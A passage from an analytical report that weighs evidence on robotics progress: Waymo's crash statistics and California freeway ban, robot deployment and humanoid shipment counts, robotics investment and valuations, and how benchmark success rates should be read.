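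Driverless taxi service in California is growing fast from a small base. According to Our World in Data, the taxis carried passengers for less than half a million miles a month until mid-2024 and for nearly five million by September 2025, but they still made only a fraction of the state's taxi trips. The roboticist Rodney Brooks calls the scale tiny compared with the number of cars in San Francisco, and argues that serving a whole market is far harder than pleasing the first few dozen customers. Mileage totals also include trips like one of his own, when the car dropped him at the wrong place after he had spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

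### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo calculates that its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Over 271.3 million miles, that means about 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020.

The Waymo figure comes from reports the company must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. It counts every crash in which someone was allegedly hurt, regardless of fault. The human figure comes from police records and official mileage estimates for the same counties. It covers only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road where Waymo operates, excluding freeways.

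Waymo then makes the two figures more comparable. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because when two human drivers collide, the human mileage total includes both cars. It gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of a city where its own cars drive most, since busy central streets are more dangerous than quiet suburbs. It also raises the human injury rate, because researchers estimate that police never hear about 32 per cent of injury crashes.

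Without that last correction, human drivers' rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have 74 per cent fewer. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes in which an airbag went off, and it found 82 per cent fewer of those.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68 per cent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The table compares the two analyses, using the institute's city results as reported by Benzinga and ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

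| Area | Waymo's miles through June 2026 | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Same, human drivers | Difference in injury crashes (Waymo) | Difference in police-reportable crashes (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
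| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer | More |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% fewer | Not studied |

The analyses give very similar results for Phoenix and Los Angeles but not for San Francisco, where Waymo finds its largest reduction and the institute finds its smallest. They cover different years and different kinds of crash, and the institute's measure includes many collisions that hurt nobody. Waymo's San Francisco result relies on a very high human crash rate, but even if the true rate were half as high, Waymo's cars would still have 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

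The Austin result is less worrying than it looks, because a few crashes could have decided it. Waymo had driven little there by the end of 2024, and the institute's overall Waymo rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), comes to only about 64 crashes in four cities.

Waymo's remaining crashes also differ from human ones. At human rates, its cars would have been in 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but they were in 15. They were in 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 at human rates, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, so its figures can't show how often its cars were hit from behind.

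### What the comparison leaves out

The human drivers in the comparison include drunk, tired and distracted people, some in old cars without modern safety equipment. Beating this average shows that replacing typical driving with Waymo's would reduce injuries, but not that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person or a professional taxi driver. The age of the cars probably explains little of the gap, though. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared injury claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 92 per cent fewer than human drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent models.

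Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to give a meaningful result for deaths alone. It reports 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, about 3 instead of 58. The cities in the comparison get almost no snow, and the method doesn't adjust for the time of day. Waymo also pools results from all its past software versions, so the average could hide a recent update that made the cars less safe.

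When a car encounters a confusing scene, it can request information from a remote worker. Waymo says an outside audit found this arrangement in line with the industry's best practice, and the crash rates already include any benefit from this help. But the safety page doesn't list an intervention rate. That rate matters for cost, because a service that needs one helper for every five cars spends much more on labor per car than one that needs one for every hundred.

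Driverless cars can cause harm without crashing. The Verge Today (2026) describes a Waymo car blocking an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March. Companies rarely have to report incidents like this to the federal regulator, so the safety statistics omit them.

### The freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" after cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones. Campbell's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) gives a different trigger, a Waymo car's attempt to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. The ban covers driverless testing as well as paid rides, but EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses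 Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that Waymo will keep testing with trained specialists.

Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, after having to halt them in California earlier in 2026. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five of Waymo's 13 areas that had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, according to Waymo, there were no injuries or collisions, and the company's cars have continued to operate on city streets.

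The ban is consistent with the safety record, which excludes freeways. A regulator also can't wait for freeway crash statistics to accumulate. On city streets, human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles by Waymo's count. If the freeway rate were similar, even a driver no better than a person would average almost five million miles per serious crash. A car travelling at 105 km/h covers 29 metres a second, so one that enters a closed lane can quickly reach the workers in it.

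The type of mistake matters more to Benaich's argument than the ban does. In a construction closure, cones and signs override the lane markings a car normally follows, and a police car weaving across the lanes to hold back traffic is even rarer. After more than 270 million miles of experience, Waymo's cars still mishandled situations that most human drivers understand without practice.

### China's robotaxis and Wayve

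Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, completed 11 million fully driverless rides in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, 175 per cent more than in 2024. That is an average of about 210,000 rides a week, just under half of Waymo's weekly figure. Stanford HAI found no comparable public data for European operators.

During an outage in Wuhan, about 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of traffic, The Rundown Robotics reports. A hundred human drivers would hardly ever stop at the same moment, so crash rates per mile are a poor guide to the risk of many cars failing at once. The newsletter also reports that Tesla's robotaxi service was still limited to Austin and that Amazon's Zoox had yet to charge passengers.

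Sacra's *Booking.com of robotaxi* places Wayve, in which Benaich has invested, among the companies that license driving software to carmakers, whereas Waymo runs its own taxi service. Licensing could put Wayve's software on far more roads than a taxi fleet reaches, but it makes progress harder to track. A carmaker may sign an agreement years before it sells a car with the software, and many such systems require a person to supervise, so miles driven with them would not be comparable to Waymo's. Benaich's evidence for Wayve is GAIA-4, a simulator, and he gives no road record to compare with Waymo's.

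### Shipped, installed, piloted or renewed

Counts of robots are harder to interpret than counts of taxi rides. Suppose a canteen orders a robot to load its dishwasher. The maker counts the robot as shipped when it leaves the factory and as installed once technicians have set it up. The canteen then runs a pilot for a few months, perhaps with one of the maker's engineers nearby to step in when the robot makes mistakes. A year later, the canteen compares the robot's cost with the wages it saves and decides whether to renew the contract or order a second one. That decision is the most informative evidence of whether the robot is useful.

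| What people count | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Robots shipped | 13,318 humanoids worldwide in 2025 | Whether anyone uses them for work |
| Robots installed | 295,000 industrial robots in China in 2024 | How much each one can do |
| Robots in a pilot | A trial on part of one production line | Whether the customer would pay the full price |
| Work for a paying customer | More than 100,000 boxes moved at one warehouse | The cost, and how much people helped |
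| Renewals and repeat orders | Rarely public | Whether the robot would suit other customers |

The installed robots in the table are mostly factory arms. China installed 295,000 of them in 2024 and the United States 34,200, according to Claw Times (2026), citing IEEE Spectrum. Worldwide humanoid shipments in 2025 were equal to less than 5 per cent of the number China installed in 2024.

Very few of those 295,000 robots can have been running a robot foundation model, since Physical Intelligence released its first, π0, only in October of that year. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* (2026) reports that the large majority of industrial robots follow a script or a remote operator. The Chinese figure is good evidence of demand for machines that do physical work, but almost no evidence about whether broad pre-training has made them more capable.

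### Warehouses

Robots that pick up and move goods are the clearest case of learned manipulation in paid use. Sereact, another of Benaich's investments, makes software for them and claims a billion picks in customers' warehouses, with one failure in 53,000. If an arm makes 600 picks an hour and works 20 hours a day, a billion picks would take about 230 arms a full year, which is well beyond a pilot. At that speed, an arm would fail about once every 88 hours of picking.

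That failure rate is unusually low. From interviews with roboticists, Epoch AI estimates that warehouse deployments of this kind succeed more than 99 per cent of the time, and possibly 99.9 per cent, which would still mean one failure in 1,000. Although Sereact may be much better than its rivals, a 50-fold gap suggests that people are counting failures differently. If an arm drops a bottle, picks it up again and carries on, one company might record a failure and another might not. The most useful number for a warehouse manager is how often somebody has to walk over and help.

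Amazon's Vulcan does similar work in the company's own warehouses. It is a nearly stationary arm that puts goods into storage compartments and takes them out, handling items from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed. When it can't handle an item, it alerts a person. Amazon keeps people out of the area where it works. Epoch AI reports that Vulcan was officially still in beta a year before its assessment.

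Boston Dynamics' Stretch robot is fully available for purchase and unloads heavy boxes from containers at sites including the clothing company Gap's warehouses. It appears to work faster than a person, but an employee has to bring it to each container. Epoch AI puts its price at $300,000 to $500,000.

Amazon has more than a million robots, most with limited autonomy. In these warehouses, the company can arrange the shelves, lighting and containers to suit the machine, so a robot handles thousands of different objects but nearly always does the same job. The robot needs some ability to generalise, since nobody has programmed a movement for each product, but a narrower one than Skild tested when it had S1 pot a plant.

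### Humanoids

Techstrong's *Bodies Brains LINKED* (2026) cites an estimate from the research firm Omdia that 13,318 humanoids were shipped worldwide in 2025. The newsletter The Robot Beat (2026) gives the same number for China alone and 15,318 for the world. One of them has probably mislabelled the figure. Either way, Chinese companies dominate, and the American companies Tesla and Figure shipped only about 150 each.

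The forecasts for 2026 vary even more. The Robot Beat cites projections of 28,000 to 100,000 deployments in China. It also cites the research firm TrendForce, which expects output to grow by 94 per cent and two Chinese makers, Unitree and AgiBot, to account for about 80 per cent of shipments. Applied to Omdia's estimate, that growth would give about 26,000 robots worldwide, fewer than the lowest projection for China.

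For humanoids, shipments are an especially poor guide to paid work, because laboratories, universities and entertainers buy the robots too. But the Chinese battery manufacturer CATL uses humanoids in a factory to plug connectors into battery packs, and claims 99 per cent reliability at human speed. Epoch AI considers this notable because the connectors hang on flexible cables, which twist and sag. At 99 per cent reliability, a line that makes 1,000 connections a day would still have ten to correct.

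In the United States, the best-documented humanoid at work is probably Digit, from Agility Robotics. Agility says Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage boxes) at a warehouse run by the logistics company GXO, according to Techstrong. A person moving one tote a minute would need about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks, to move that many, so the robots' work over the whole deployment may amount to less than one employee's year.

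Figure's record is similar in size. Its robots' best-known job was loading sheet-metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina. Techstrong lists 1,250 hours for the company, or about 31 forty-hour weeks for one robot. Like Agility's total, this number comes from the company and is unaudited. Figure has also published an hour of unedited video of a robot sorting parcels. Epoch AI treats this as a demonstration because it knew of no customer using the robot for that job.

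It isn't clear which company first turned a pilot into a lasting contract. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Milestone Tracker (2026)* (2026) compared nine humanoids, including Tesla's Optimus and Unitree's G1, as of April 2026, and concluded that only Digit had gone all the way from pilot to paying customer. But Figure says it has had robots with a paying customer since December 2024, according to The Robot Report (2026). The two may define a commercial customer differently, since a company can pay for a pilot. New Market Pitch didn't give any of the nine a clear yes for having spread across several sites, which repeat orders would normally lead to.

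### Homes

The robots people already buy for their homes mostly vacuum floors or mow lawns. Epoch AI notes that these machines are common even though they do very little, and takes this as a sign of strong demand for more capable robots. Today's vacuums and mowers succeed for much the same reason as warehouse arms, because the job hardly changes from day to day and a missed patch of carpet does no damage.

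Epoch AI considers folding laundry and tidying up the closest to becoming the next tasks that companies sell robots to do. Robots have done both in homes they had never been in before. Cooking, cleaning a kitchen and taking out the rubbish are further off, partly because homes keep changing. A canteen can buy 500 identical mugs to suit its robot, but few families would accept having to retrain a robot whenever they bought a new pan.

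A household robot that takes five times as long as a person to fold the washing is still useful if it works while everyone is out. But it needs to be reliable enough to leave alone, because a robot that needs help every ten minutes saves its owner no time.

### What software does the work?

Waymo's cars depend heavily on learned models, but Waymo developed its system for a single job. The first lesson in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) is that a car needs several kinds of sensor, not just cameras. Even so, driving software has moved some way in the direction Benaich describes. Sacra reports that newer companies have replaced hand-written rules and maps with neural networks, and much of their physical testing with simulation, which lets them enter new cities faster. A car that drives well in an unfamiliar city has generalised to a new place,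 though its task is the same.

Of the robot deployments, Sereact's is closest to Benaich's description. Its latest system, Cortex 2.0, combines a vision-language-action model with a world model. The billion picks probably include many by earlier software, since Cortex 2.0 is new. They are evidence of reliability at one familiar job, but not of skill at unfamiliar tasks.

Skild has perhaps the best claim to have put a general robot model to work. The Next Web reports, in a very favourable article, that Skild's software runs hundreds of factory machines and brings in revenue. But Skild usually fine-tunes the model for each job first. The article doesn't break down the machines by task or give the number of repeat customers.

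Across the field, Epoch AI found that the companies attempting the hardest jobs, in homes and in complex assembly, all use pre-trained models, but their robots weren't yet reliable enough at those jobs for wide commercial use. Customers were already paying for simpler jobs, such as warehouse picking and delivery, that purpose-built systems could handle. Epoch AI made this assessment before S1 and GEN-1.5 appeared, and Skild's robot at Foxconn is one sign that the division between these two kinds of work may be shifting.

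The division has an economic cause. A business that wants a robot today will choose a job that stays the same, because a machine for that job is cheaper and more dependable. So the first profitable jobs are the ones where the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks is worth least. Existing deployments are therefore weak evidence for Benaich's claim, but their reliance on older engineering doesn't count much against it, because GPT-2 had no large paying market either.

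## What does the money invested in robotics show?

Investment in humanoid robots rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025, according to State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids*. Figure alone raised more than $1 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $39 billion, 15 times its value 19 months earlier. In the 2024 edition of his report, Benaich had forecast that investment in humanoids would trail off within a year because the companies would struggle to reach product-market fit, the point at which customers want a product enough to keep buying it.

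The forecast followed from a sensible view of humanoids. In 2024 Air Street Press described them as expensive to buy, slower and less reliable than a person, and dependent on maintenance and a cloud connection. The buyer is betting that the cost per hour will eventually fall below that of human labour. Ordinary robot arms with AI software could already do most warehouse jobs cheaply, so it wasn't clear what a humanoid would add.

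In the post-mortem, the authors say they wrongly assumed that investors would wait for customers. Investors were paying for the possibility that foundation models would turn robots into a platform for many industries, a story whose pull the authors call "narrative gravity". They accept that they were wrong about the money but consider the commercial question open. To settle it, they plan to watch contract renewals, how much of the time customers use their robots, intervention rates, and maintenance and installation costs.

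This is a fair account of the error, but the report still maintains that humanoids may not work commercially. That claim has no deadline, unlike the original forecast, which had a deadline of one year.

### Figure's share of the total

The authors write that one company "carries most of the story". That is true of the jump in valuation but not of the rise in funding. Sacra's *Figure AI* lists an earlier round of $675 million in February 2024, and TIME gives the same amount. If the yearly totals include both of Figure's rounds, and the second was exactly $1 billion, the money divides like this:

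| | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | $0.675 billion | $1 billion | 48% |
| All other humanoid companies | $0.725 billion | $2 billion | 176% |
| Total | $1.4 billion | $3 billion | 114% |

Figure received 48 per cent of the money in 2024 and 33 per cent in 2025. Its rivals' funding grew faster and accounted for about $1.3 billion of the $1.6 billion increase. Even without Figure, the 2025 total would have been higher than the 2024 total including Figure, so the forecast would still have failed.

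A few large rounds can still make the growth rate almost meaningless, because it depends on when they close, and those dates don't affect what robots can do. If Figure had closed its second round four months later, in January 2026, the 2025 total would have been $2 billion and the increase only 43 per cent. If it had closed its first round two months earlier, in December 2023, investment would have appeared to quadruple.

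### Why the totals differ

Figure's share also depends on the estimate of total investment. The robot maker Humanoid expected investment in humanoids to exceed $4 billion in 2025, which would put Figure's share at about a quarter. The post-mortem takes its lower total from the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Global Robotics Industry Funding Report 2025* (2025), which covers more than 17,500 companies.

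Other counts include more kinds of machine. The venture firm F-Prime has a category for "general purpose robotics", which covers humanoids and other AI-driven machines (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). Sapphire Ventures, also an investor, counts physical AI, and Synaptic's *From Bits to Atoms* counts robotics and physical AI together.

| Who counted | What they counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
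| State of AI Report | Humanoids | $1.4 billion | About $3 billion |
| F-Prime | General-purpose robotics | $2 billion | $5 billion |
| Sapphire Ventures | Physical AI | $12.7 billion | $21.8 billion |
| Synaptic | Robotics and physical AI | About $23 billion | About $40.7 billion |

Synaptic's 2024 figure is calculated from the 74 per cent growth it reports. The four rows can't be added together, because each could include Figure's funding round. Sapphire's and Synaptic's figures for 2025 differ by almost $19 billion, although their categories have similar names.

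Acquisitions may explain some differences of this kind. F-Prime attributes 63 per cent of all robotics investment to defence, partly because of deals such as the $4.1 billion acquisition of Blue Halo. Buying a company doesn't necessarily pay for new research. Still, every count in the table rose by more than 70 per cent, so investment is booming whichever of these definitions is used.

Benaich's 2026 launch essay includes no total for robotics funding. Its large investment figures are about data centres, including the roughly $733 billion in capital spending that four American cloud companies plan for 2026. That is 18 times Synaptic's total for robotics in 2025.

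### Funding in 2026

Humanoid developers are on pace to raise a record $10 billion in 2026, according to CB Insights, which tracks private companies. That estimate extrapolates from part of the year, so one very large early funding round can inflate it. Self-driving companies have raised much more, with Waymo, Wayve and Waabi taking in a combined $18 billion in the first quarter. Developers of industrial humanoids made more deals that quarter, 17 compared with 10 for autonomous driving.

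These are some of the largest recent rounds for robot models, world models and humanoids:

| Company | New money | Valuation | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skild | $1.4 billion | $14 billion | Completed |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | About $4.5 billion | Announced in March |
| Generalist | $400 million | $2 billion | Announced in June |
| Figure | $1 billion | $38 billion before the new money | In talks in October |
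| Physical Intelligence | At least $1 billion | About $20 billion | In talks in October |

Skild's terms come from Sapphire Ventures, and Generalist's come from Dotson (2026) in *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence*. AMI Labs, which develops world models, had disclosed no funding before its March round, according to Sacra's *AMI Labs*. Its backers include NVIDIA, Samsung and Toyota Ventures.

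The last two rows could still change. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report on the company's negotiations. *Nvidia eyes major investment in Figure AI robotics* (The News International, 2026) reports that NVIDIA has discussed investing another $1 billion in Figure, and *Figure AI Investment from Nvidia Values Firm at $38B* (Blake, 2026) gives the valuation.

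That price would be no higher than Figure's valuation a year earlier. *390亿美元，全球具身智能顶流Figure的三重泡沫* (周, 2026), a summary of a Forbes profile, also gives $38 billion as the valuation before the 2025 investment. A board member described the new fundraising as an extension of the 2025 round, which would explain the unchanged price. Figure declined to confirm that it was raising money.

Agility, the maker of Digit, chose to go public by merging with Churchill Capital Corp XI, a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC). A SPAC raises money on the stock market and then looks for a private company to merge with. Le Fil Robotique's *Les actionnaires de Churchill Capital XI approuvent la SPAC de 2,5 milliards* (2026) reports that Churchill's shareholders approved the $2.5 billion merger on 2 November 2026. A listed company has to publish audited accounts, so outsiders should eventually learn how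 much customers pay Agility and whether it makes or loses money on the work.

Company valuations don't closely follow results. Agility's Digit has one of the best-documented work records of any humanoid, yet Figure's valuation is about 15 times the price of the Agility merger. Generalist has published a scaling law and success rates on real robots, but investors valued it in June at a tenth of the valuation Physical Intelligence was discussing in October.

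Activant Capital's *Robots* (2026) similarly compares Figure with FANUC, the world's largest maker of industrial robots. Figure had shipped about 150 robots when it reached a valuation of $39 billion. FANUC had installed more than a million and had annual revenue of about $5.5 billion, but its market value was about $36 billion. Activant also notes that Figure's valuation exceeded a Goldman Sachs forecast of $38 billion for the whole humanoid market in 2035. This comparison is weaker, because forecasts of market size usually describe one year's sales, while a company's value depends on its profits over many years.

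### What a valuation measures

A private company's valuation is the price of its newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares. Someone who invests $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion, including the new money, gets about 2.6 per cent of the company. Nobody has bought the other 97.4 per cent at that price, and its owners might get much less if they all tried to sell.

Investors may also think Figure will probably fail. Suppose an investor gives it a 4 per cent chance of becoming worth $1 trillion and assumes it will otherwise be worth nothing. Its expected value is then $40 billion, so investing at a $39 billion valuation looks reasonable, leaving aside the years of waiting. The post-mortem calls this "option value". Investors can therefore accept that valuation without believing that humanoids work now or are likely to work soon.

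Dina (2026) reports in *China's Psibot hits $1.48bn betting on 'world models'* that the Chinese robotics company reached a $1.48bn valuation in July, while its founder put the "GPT-2 moment" for embodied AI two years away. Less than three months later, Benaich described robotics as approaching that moment. Investors were evidently willing to fund Psibot even though its founder thought the moment was further off than Benaich did.

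### Is funding evidence of technical progress?

Investors' judgment is worth taking seriously because they see more than outsiders do and lose money if they are wrong. Some are also experts. OpenAI, whose staff could judge a neural network better than most fund managers, had invested in Figure, Physical Intelligence and the humanoid maker 1X by late 2024. The $18 billion for three driving companies also suggests that investors respond to results, since one of the three, Waymo, already had a large paid service.

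But funding is evidence of progress in robotics only if investors would have paid less without that progress. The post-mortem gives reason to doubt this for humanoids. It says foundation models made general-purpose robots "feel newly plausible", and much of that feeling may have come from the success of language models. Figure also reached its $39 billion valuation in September 2025, two months before Generalist published GEN-0 and almost a year before S1 and GEN-1.5. Investors may have seen early versions of such work, and π0.5 was already public, but the 2025 surge can't have been a response to the published results that best support Benaich's claim.

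Investors also copy one another. Fortune (2025) cites a McKinsey count of about 50 companies that had each raised at least $100 million to develop humanoids, including about 20 in China and 15 in North America. This funding would be strong evidence if the investors had each tested a robot, but almost none if they were afraid of missing out, and the count doesn't show which was the case. Government incentives partly explain China's lead, so some of the investment there may be a response to policy. Brooks names humanoids as one of the two areas with the most hype.

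Sacra names Parkway Venture Capital as the lead investor in Figure's 2025 round, and lead investors usually negotiate the terms, including the price. According to 周, the terms reserved $1.2 billion for Parkway and another little-known firm, Align Ventures, neither of which had enough assets to invest that much. They raised the money through pools set up to buy shares in Figure alone, and Align accepted contributions as small as $100,000. Chip makers such as NVIDIA and Qualcomm invested at the same price, so some well-informed buyers accepted it. But the people who invested through the pools are unlikely to have examined Figure's robots.

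NVIDIA has its own reasons to invest widely. Air Street Press wrote in 2024 that the company works with every potential partner, "regardless of their success prospects", and uses what it learns to build its own software. It also earns money when robot developers buy computing power. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure Commits $3.5 Billion To Nvidia-Backed Nscale* that Figure has promised $3.5 billion to a computing provider that NVIDIA backs, though Figure had raised only $1.9 billion in total. NVIDIA could therefore benefit from Figure's spending even if Figure never sold many robots. Jensen Huang's public statements deserve the same caution. In January 2026 he called the "ChatGPT moment" for physical AI "nearly here", and two months later he announced that physical AI "has arrived".

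Figure has to raise much more money to meet a commitment of that size, which gives it a strong incentive to impress investors. Its founder, Brett Adcock, publicly described a fleet of robots doing a whole operation at BMW's factory. According to 周, BMW said that one robot was working and a second was there to take over while the first charged. In June 2026 Figure released a video showing four robots at the factory, but BMW said only one of them did the work. BMW confirms that Figure's robots have moved about 90,000 parts, so the work was real but on a smaller scale than the publicity implied.

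Fortune (2025) reported the disagreement with BMW in April, five months before the $39 billion round. Investors could have read about it, and they still paid 15 times the previous price. They may have decided that one working robot was enough, or that the number of robots at BMW hardly mattered to a bet on the distant future. Either way, the price did not closely reflect what Figure's robots were doing at the time.

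Funding can also cause progress, even when it isn't evidence of any. Robot developers need recordings and factories before they have much to sell. If an hour of recorded work cost $30 in wages and equipment, Generalist's $400 million would buy about 13 million hours, roughly 25 times as many as it used for GEN-1. The company has other expenses, and such a large collection would also have to stay varied. But if robot models continue to improve with more data, this money makes better models more likely, whatever the investors' reasons.

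Air Street Press' *Embodied AI is hitting its stride* notes the surge of investment in humanoids but compares the field to autonomous driving in about 2017, with a long way to go before safe use at scale. Apple later abandoned its car project, and Cruise and Uber both suffered serious setbacks after accidents involving pedestrians, while Waymo succeeded. People could have correctly inferred from the investment of that period that driverless taxis would eventually work, but they could have inferred little about which company would succeed or how many years it would take.

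### The forecasting record

The humanoid forecast is one of 69 that Benaich and his co-authors have graded since 2018. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48 per cent, or 57 per cent with half credit for partial hits. The ten forecasts from the 2025 edition did worse, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

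The State of AI Report team grades its own forecasts, and on the website's accuracy page it advises readers to be suspicious of partial hits. With half credit for partial hits, the 2025 forecasts score 45 per cent, but only 20 per cent were fully correct. The team also publishes a reason for each verdict and says it never edits a forecast after publication, so readers can check the grades.

The State of AI Report sorts its forecasts in a way that makes its record on investment look slightly better than it was. It calls the humanoid forecast its worst recent miss and attributes the error to misjudging capital markets, but the scorecard lists that forecast under "industry". Moving it to "investment" would lower that category's score on forecasts up to 2024 from 38 per cent to 30. Both percentages are based on only four or five forecasts, so neither is a reliable guide to the next one.

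Only one other graded forecast is directly about physical AI. In 2019 the State of AI Report predicted that no self-driving company would drive more than 15 million miles that year, and Waymo, the leader, drove 1.45 million. One of the two forecasts was right, but both were sceptical, so neither is comparable to Benaich's optimism about robots in 2026.

None of the nine forecasts for 2027 concerns robots, so the 2027 edition will have no robotics prediction to grade. The nearest forecast is that an AI agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without a model upgrade. A robot might do this, but Benaich doesn't link the forecast to robots. The post-mortem recommends that a robotics forecast specify whether it is about technical ability, repeat deployment, the profit on each robot or investor demand.

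## How reliable are robots when outsiders test them?

Researchers outside the robot companies have found that robots can be fairly reliable at short jobs they have trained for but fail at most jobs they haven't. Outsiders have mostly tested models that anyone can download or rent, which excludes Generalist's GEN-1.5 and Skild's S1. S1's score of 66 per cent came from Skild's own test.

### Epoch AI's review of 14 tasks

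In February 2026, before either of those models appeared, Epoch AI reviewed how well the best available robot could do each of 14 tasks. It used company demonstrations, research papers, records of commercial use and interviews with roboticists, and ran no trials of its own. It put each task in one of five classes after considering how often robots succeed, how fast they are compared with a person, what they cost to buy and run, and whether they can handle new places and objects.

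| Class | Industrial | Household | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture | Cooking simple meals | |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects | Watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish | |
| Validated in the lab | Sorting parcels | Folding laundry; tidying a bedroom | |
| Pilot | | | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
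| Full commercial use | Picking varied items | | Inspecting things under water |

Robots were already doing all three navigation tasks outside the laboratory, but only one of the other 11. Epoch AI says this is because small errors matter less in navigation. A robot that is 10 centimetres off course can still cross a room, but an error that size would make it miss a glass it was reaching for.

The laundry results show that robots are more reliable when they handle less variety. Physical Intelligence reported 95 per cent success on T-shirts and shorts, and 75 per cent on harder items such as jeans. A robot from another company, DYNA Robotics, folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help and got about five wrong. DYNA's robot also folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months, and 99 per cent passed the quality check. Physical Intelligence's robot, however,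 had folded 50 items that were new to it, in a home it hadn't been in before.

Loading the canteen's dishwasher would count as cleaning a kitchen. Figure's humanoid could load glasses, bowls and plates, add detergent and start the machine, working about 40 per cent more slowly than a person. It didn't handle forks or knives, and Figure hadn't shown it working in a second kitchen. Robots were much further behind on furniture assembly. The closest attempt was a robot at Berkeley that held one kind of plank in place while a person drove all the screws.

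Epoch AI considers speed a smaller problem than transfer to new settings, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. But it also found that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. At those speeds, a robot working 20 hours would do only 25 to 83 per cent of what a person does in eight.

Many of the demonstrations came from companies, so Epoch AI's review is more an outside judgement of their evidence than an independent measurement. The review is also becoming outdated. Epoch AI's definition of cooking included learning new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, which it said no robot had attempted. Six months later, Skild showed a robot making pancakes after a single video.

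The review also describes a Toyota Research Institute study that compared a pre-trained model, fine-tuned for the tests, with models trained for one task each. In 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, the pre-trained model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly all tasks. Like Generalist's GEN-0 results, this is good evidence that pre-training helps with tasks a robot is then trained on, but not that it helps with unfamiliar ones.

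### Where the 12 per cent comes from

Stanford HAI's AI Index highlights two success rates for robots, 89.4 per cent in simulation and 12 per cent on "real household tasks". The institute's summary, *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), gives folding clothes and washing dishes as examples of the household tasks. Both figures come from simulations, so the gap between them doesn't show that robots work well in simulation but fail in real homes.

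The 12 per cent comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of 1,000 activities based on surveys about which chores people want robots to do. The robots perform them in what BEHAVIOR's organisers call "virtual home environments". For a 2025 contest, BEHAVIOR (2025) gave teams 50 of the activities and 10,000 demonstrations recorded by people. The winning team, Robot Learning Collective, built its policy on Physical Intelligence's π0.5. According to BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard*, the policy fully completed 12.4 per cent of its attempts in the final test and scored 26 per cent with partial credit.

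A method called EquAct achieved a success rate of 89.4 per cent on RLBench, where the best result in 2022 was about 48 per cent.

| | RLBench | BEHAVIOR contest, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Simulation | Simulation |
| Tasks | 18 short ones, such as stacking objects | 50 full-length household chores |
| What the robot does | Handles objects | Moves around a home and uses two arms |
| Demonstrations per task | 100 | 200 on average |
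| Best completion rate | 89.4% | 12.4% |

The two figures compare short jobs with long ones and don't measure the difference between simulation and reality. Length alone could explain the whole gap. If a chore consists of steps that are each as hard as an RLBench task, a robot with an 89.4 per cent chance at each step would complete 19 in a row about 12 per cent of the time. The contest's demonstrations lasted about seven minutes on average, so 19 steps would mean one every 23 seconds or so, which is plausible for housework.

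The 12.4 per cent result also dates from November 2025. BEHAVIOR doubled the number of tasks to 100 for its 2026 contest, and the winners are due to be announced on 4 November.

Stanford HAI includes another robotics benchmark, ResponsibleRobotBench, which counts a task as a success only if the robot also avoids hazards such as fire and electricity. The best model, GPT-4o, succeeded 64 per cent of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score is a poor guide to what current models can do.

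### Tests on real robots

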